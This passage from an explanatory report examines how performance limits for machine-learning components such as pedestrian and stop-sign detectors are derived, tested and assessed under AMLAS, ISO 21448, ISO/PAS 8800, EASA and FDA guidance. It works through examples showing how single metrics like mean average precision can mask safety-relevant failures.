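If there is 80 per cent confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, it needs more driving than the old one did, because the calculation uses this assumption in place of 90 per cent confidence that the car meets the goal. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city. For a neural network, even 99 per cent confidence may be hard to justify, because retraining can change its output for any image. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly that a bad fix to ordinary software can do unlimited damage, and that only long failure-free use gives confidence that it has not.

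### Evidence from a component that controls nothing

Developers can collect many encounters cheaply by running a new component in shadow mode in human-driven cars. An encounter counts towards the 15,000 only if somebody checks whether the component was right. If the check catches only 80 per cent of misses, a record without failures must cover about 18,700 encounters to support the same limit.

Recordings often show what the right answer was. Salako and Muhammad cite a US field trial of collision warnings in which cars recorded video and stored sensor data ten times a second. Analysts later sorted the results into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system correctly gave no alert.

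Judging an output is harder when it changes what happens next. If a monitor brakes and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary, and engineers must reconstruct from the recording what would have happened without it. Testing a component without letting it control the car avoids this problem, unless the driver brakes at the same moment. But the recordings then do not show whether the car would have stopped in time if the component had been controlling it. Engineers have to simulate that too, so the performance claim also depends on the simulation being accurate.

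The driver also affects which situations occur. A driver who slows down before every crossing gives the component more time to detect people than a faster approach would. A year of such driving can support a claim about the share of pedestrians the component detects when a person is driving. To claim that the car will avoid hitting pedestrians, engineers also need tests in which the component's output controls the brakes.

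## What standards, guidance and regulators ask for

A developer who has set a limit for a detector and tested it must still convince an outside assessor. Standards and regulatory guidance describe the evidence both should expect, but leave most choices about performance to the developer.

AMLAS, the University of York's assurance method, applies to machine-learning components in any industry. Two documents from the standards bodies ISO and IEC also apply across industries. TS 4213 covers measuring classifiers, and TR 5469 covers functional safety with AI. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 cover road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) writes guidance for aviation, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes it for medical devices.

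| Document | Who defines a correct output? | Does it name metrics? | Does it set a minimum score for models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | The developer, from the system's safety requirements | As examples | No |
| ISO 21448 | The carmaker | The carmaker chooses them | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The carmaker or supplier | The developer chooses them | No |
| EASA guidance | The applicant, from the intended function | The applicant chooses them | No |
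| FDA guidance on detection in medical images | The company, including the rule for matching a mark to a lesion | Yes, such as sensitivity and specificity | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Whoever supplies the labels | Yes, with formulas | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | The developer | No fixed set | No |

### The requirements stage of AMLAS

AMLAS guides developers through six stages in building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In the second stage, they turn the component's safety requirements into requirements for the model. They must then support the claims that the model meets its requirements and that those requirements are a valid translation of what the system needs. The argument depends on the system's safety requirements being right, which engineers must establish separately.

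*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* makes performance and robustness requirements compulsory. Performance requirements set limits on measured quantities such as accuracy. Robustness requirements cover inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, for example because of flooded roads or a failing sensor. Both must concern outputs that the safety assessment has linked to a hazard, so a general measure of performance is not enough. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, though both reduce accuracy equally. The tolerable level of risk can come from an existing system, an existing standard, or the views of experts and users.

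It is hard to translate a requirement into a measurable rule. For example, the guidance turns "identify pedestrians in their correct position" into a rule that no box the detector draws may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A box around one foot would satisfy this rule, and so would a detector that never drew a box. Developers therefore need further requirements on misses and on boxes that are too small. The guidance also gives an accuracy of 0.93 for detecting people in a defined area, but only as an illustration, and it does not derive the figure.

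Developers usually validate the requirements by asking experts to review them or by simulating a system that meets them. Simulation directly tests whether the requirements are sufficient, but the result depends on which errors engineers include. For example, a detector that must find signs in 95 per cent of frames could meet that requirement while missing either scattered frames or every frame of one sign in twenty, so engineers should simulate both.

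### What the 2025 version adds

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, published a peer-reviewed account of AMLAS with a worked example about stop signs. It is the same example that Hawkins used in his report for the British Standards Institution. The component has three requirements:

- It must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of frames when the sign is within 80 metres.
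- The probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists must be under 1 per cent in each frame.
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

Paterson and colleagues write that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, but, like Hawkins, they replace all three requirements with a mean average precision of at least 0.90, because this score combines recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes. As the earlier calculation showed, a detector can reach 0.90 while missing too many signs. It can also fail the other two requirements.

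Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with a stop sign and 1,000 without. A detector finds 950 of the signs but reports a sign in 100 of the empty images, always with lower confidence than any of its correct detections. Its average precision is 0.95, but its false-alarm rate in empty images is 10 per cent, ten times the limit. Developers could remove the false alarms by raising the confidence threshold. However, average precision is calculated across all thresholds, so it doesn't show whether the threshold used in the car is high enough.

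The requirement on position has a similar problem. Suppose the car estimates a sign's distance from the size of its bounding box, and the detector gives a sign 40 metres away the box it would have at 42 metres. The intersection over union is (40/42)², or 0.91, which passes the usual tests, but the 2-metre error exceeds the 1.2-metre limit. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that every box with too little overlap also violates the distance limit. A safety argument needs the converse, that every box that violates the distance limit also has too little overlap.

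For robustness, the required score must hold as six features vary: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. The first three have four settings each, and the others have three. If developers change one feature at a time from clear conditions, they test 16 conditions. If the requirement covers every combination, they test 1,728, including heavy rain on a damaged sign in the dark. The requirement should therefore state whether it covers every combination, and whether 0.90 must hold in each condition or only on average.

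The example makes AMLAS easier to follow but does not give a general method for writing requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (a lead developer of AMLAS) write that neither AMLAS nor SACE, York's companion method for whole autonomous systems, gives detailed guidance on how to define and structure requirements for a model. Both methods also lack criteria for judging such requirements and ways to show that they trace back to the system. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call this a significant gap because ambiguous requirements can undermine the safety of the whole system. The York derivation for lane keeping was a later attempt to fill it.

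### Road vehicles

ISO 21448, first published as a full edition in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when a function works as designed. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. The carmaker must reduce the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO 21448 distinguishes between an acceptance criterion, which sets how much risk is tolerable, and a validation target, which sets how much evidence is needed to argue that the vehicle meets that criterion. The carmaker must choose and justify both figures, neither of which is a score for a model. For example, a carmaker might accept one dangerous unnecessary stop per million kilometres. By the zero-failure rule, a matching validation target would be about 3 million kilometres without such a stop.

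ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI in vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the vehicle, set requirements for the data, and argue that their evidence is sufficient. They still have to decide, for instance, whether detecting a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames is enough. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is faster to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard. ISO normally has to renew, convert or withdraw a PAS after three years.

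### Aviation

Aviation regulators set numerical limits on how often an aircraft's failure conditions may occur, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic ones, but set no such limits for machine-learning models. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, lists questions an authority might ask an applicant. Some concern the limits of the operational domain, how the applicant selected and labelled the data, and how the evidence links to the safety assessment. Another is how the applicant verified that the model performs its function "at an appropriate level of performance" and meets its generalization and robustness properties. The applicant must therefore work out what "appropriate" means for each function.

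EASA bases part of its framework on how much people rely on the system. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention at the time. A system that warns taxiing pilots about a "No Entry" sign would be Level 1. A version that can also brake the aircraft would probably be Level 2, even if it used the same network.

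The agency applies a similar principle to development tools. A tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output, but it does if engineers rely on unchecked output in safety work. By the same reasoning, a model that drafts reference labels would need more scrutiny if some labels go unreviewed.

EASA also acknowledges that engineers may not be able to describe a trained model fully by passing requirements down from the system, as they do for conventional software, but its guidance leaves part of this problem to developers. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), a preprint, notes that the operational domain and operational design domain are central to EASA's approach, but that developers get no further guidance on how to define them. This resembles the criticism of AMLAS that developers know what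 to produce but have little help in producing it.

EASA's rules are still incomplete. In March 2024 it published the second issue of its concept paper, which covers Levels 1 and 2. On 3 June 2026 it released a proposed third issue, which it says adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), symbolic AI and Level 3. Comments were due by 12 August.

EASA's formal rulemaking began with NPA 2025-07, a proposal published on 10 November 2025. It responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without setting a number, and requires developers to declare the metrics they used. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular parts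 of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that it was planned for 2026.

Industry is writing its own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, alongside these rules. SAE's G-34 committee and EUROCAE's WG-114 were still working on it together in 2025. It is a process standard, like DO-178C for conventional software, and is meant to specify which activities and evidence a project needs. Each project would still have to derive its own acceptable miss rate from the aircraft's safety assessment.

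### Medical devices

The FDA's 2012 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, updated in 2022, is more specific about measurement than the car and aviation documents. A company should describe its reference standard and report sensitivity (the medical term for recall) with confidence intervals. It should also explain how it decides whether a mark has found a lesion. One company might count any overlap between the mark and the lesion, while another might require the centre of the mark to lie inside the lesion. The same marks could then give different sensitivities, so an assessor cannot compare products by percentage alone.

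When the software assists a doctor, the company may also need a reader study, in which doctors interpret images with and without it. The study measures whether the software improves doctors' decisions, which a test of the software alone cannot show. A highly sensitive detector could still help little if it mainly marks lesions that doctors would have found anyway.

Many devices reach the US market after the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device serves as the benchmark, so the FDA doesn't need a fixed minimum score for each disease. This is practical, but small losses can accumulate. If each new device were allowed to be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the previous one, sensitivity could fall by 10 points over five generations. Comparing each device with the first one, or with independent evidence about patients, would prevent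 this.

In January 2025 the FDA issued broader draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. The draft recommends that companies provide performance results for relevant patient groups and plans for monitoring devices after sale. FDA guidance is not binding, so a company can propose another approach if it can justify it.

### General documents on metrics and functional safety

ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, gives formulas for classification measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and describes how to compare models fairly. Two laboratories that follow it should compute the same recall from the same outputs and labels, but recall may still be the wrong measure for a particular hazard. Because the standard covers classification, it also does not address other requirements for a pedestrian detector, such as how early it must detect someone.

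ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report on AI in safety functions, so it provides information but sets no requirements. It sorts uses of AI by how directly they affect safety, and AI technologies by how well existing safety methods apply to them. Developers can apply existing functional-safety standards in full to one class of technology, but no known set of methods is enough for another. A deep network that detects people falls outside the class that existing standards fully cover, so its developer needs additional evidence, such as robustness tests and monitoring during use. ISO and IEC plan to add requirements in a further series, TS 22440.

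### The research agenda of the National Academies

The 2025 study by the US National Academies is not a standard, but it describes what regulators and developers would need in order to set better limits. It finds that public data sets exist for only very few safety-critical applications. It calls for new ones that divide each task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. The aim would be to train a component whose risk stays below a tolerable level even when the frequencies of the scenarios change. In the notation used earlier for situations:

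risk = the sum over all scenarios s of P(s) × λ(s) × h(s)

The new term, h(s), is the harm that a failure in scenario s would cause. Suppose the tolerable risk is 0.05 on some scale of harm, and a detector meets people in two scenarios:

| Scenario | Harm per miss | Miss rate | Risk per encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person crosses ahead of the car | 10 | 1% | 0.10 |
| A person stands on the pavement | 0.1 | 20% | 0.02 |

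In a town where 10 per cent of encounters are with people crossing, the overall risk is an acceptable 0.028. Where half are, the risk is 0.06, which is too high. Keeping the risk tolerable for any mixture of people crossing and people on the pavement requires a separate limit for each group, which a single recall figure could not express. The detector must miss at most 0.5 per cent of people crossing, but it could miss up to half of those on the pavement.

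The National Academies warn that a model built to handle every mixture of conditions may be so conservative that it performs poorly, and they suggest methods that adapt as conditions change. Their proposal also requires someone to assign a harm to each error. The harm from missing a pedestrian depends on the car's speed, brakes and other sensors, so a shared data set would have to assume a typical vehicle. That data set would help researchers compare detectors, but a carmaker would have to replace the assumed harms with those for its own car before using the result for approval.

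The study also asks for metrics beyond task accuracy. It distinguishes tests of a model from tests of the whole system in its intended surroundings, and considers three qualities for both. Reliability is good performance in expected conditions, robustness is good performance when conditions differ somewhat from those expected, and resilience is the ability to cope with or recover from the unexpected. Machine-learning researchers have mostly studied model reliability and largely ignored resilience. The National Academies conclude that "generalized performance metrics are not generally sufficient for evaluating safety", and call for research on metrics for specific scenarios and tasks.

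The National Academies describe a practical procedure for setting the accuracy target. Developers plot accuracy against the amount of training data and estimate how much more data each improvement would need. They then weigh the cost of that data against the remaining errors and the cost of handling them elsewhere in the system. This is more realistic than setting a target no model could reach, but it is safe only if the rest of the system does handle the errors.

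The study also suggests having several teams write the requirements independently and taking good agreement between them as a sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is useful evidence, but all the teams could overlook the same thing, just as independently written programs have failed on the same inputs.

### Fixed limits or argued ones

Regulators could simplify this by setting a fixed limit, such as a recall of 0.95 for every pedestrian detector. A fixed limit is easy to check, treats competitors alike, and prevents a developer from lowering the requirement after a disappointing test. It also protects against faulty reasoning. The published derivations for runway signs and lane keeping contain gaps and errors, although safety specialists wrote them, and an assessor with little time or expertise might miss such mistakes in a long argument.

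A required recall of 0.95 has no fixed meaning unless the regulator also specifies the test images, the labels, the matching rule and the confidence threshold. Developers can choose easy images if they supply their own, or train for the standard set if the regulator publishes one. The same minimum may also be too strict for a detector backed up by radar and too lenient when a car's braking depends on the detector alone.

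A limit justified by argument can take account of all this, but its quality depends on the people who write and review the argument. The stop-sign example shows how easily a plausible score can replace the requirements it was meant to represent. A developer also has an incentive to argue for a limit that its existing model already meets. Independent review reduces this danger only if the reviewers can repeat the calculations and see the test data.

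It is better for the regulator to fix the limit where harm occurs and for the developer to argue for the limit on the model. Aviation already fixes limits of the first kind, per flight hour. For the runway-sign warning, a regulator could require, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 2 signs in 10,000 go unconfirmed, tested on signs that the developer did not choose. The developer could then set whatever target for recall per image it found useful during design.

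Setting a limit on harm is harder where society has not agreed on a tolerable risk. Paterson and colleagues suggest deriving the permitted number of missed stop signs from the performance of a careful and competent human driver. Regulators could start there, but someone must first measure how often such drivers miss stop signs, and in which conditions. Until then, regulators can at least require developers to state their limit and its justification before the final test, so that the result cannot influence either.
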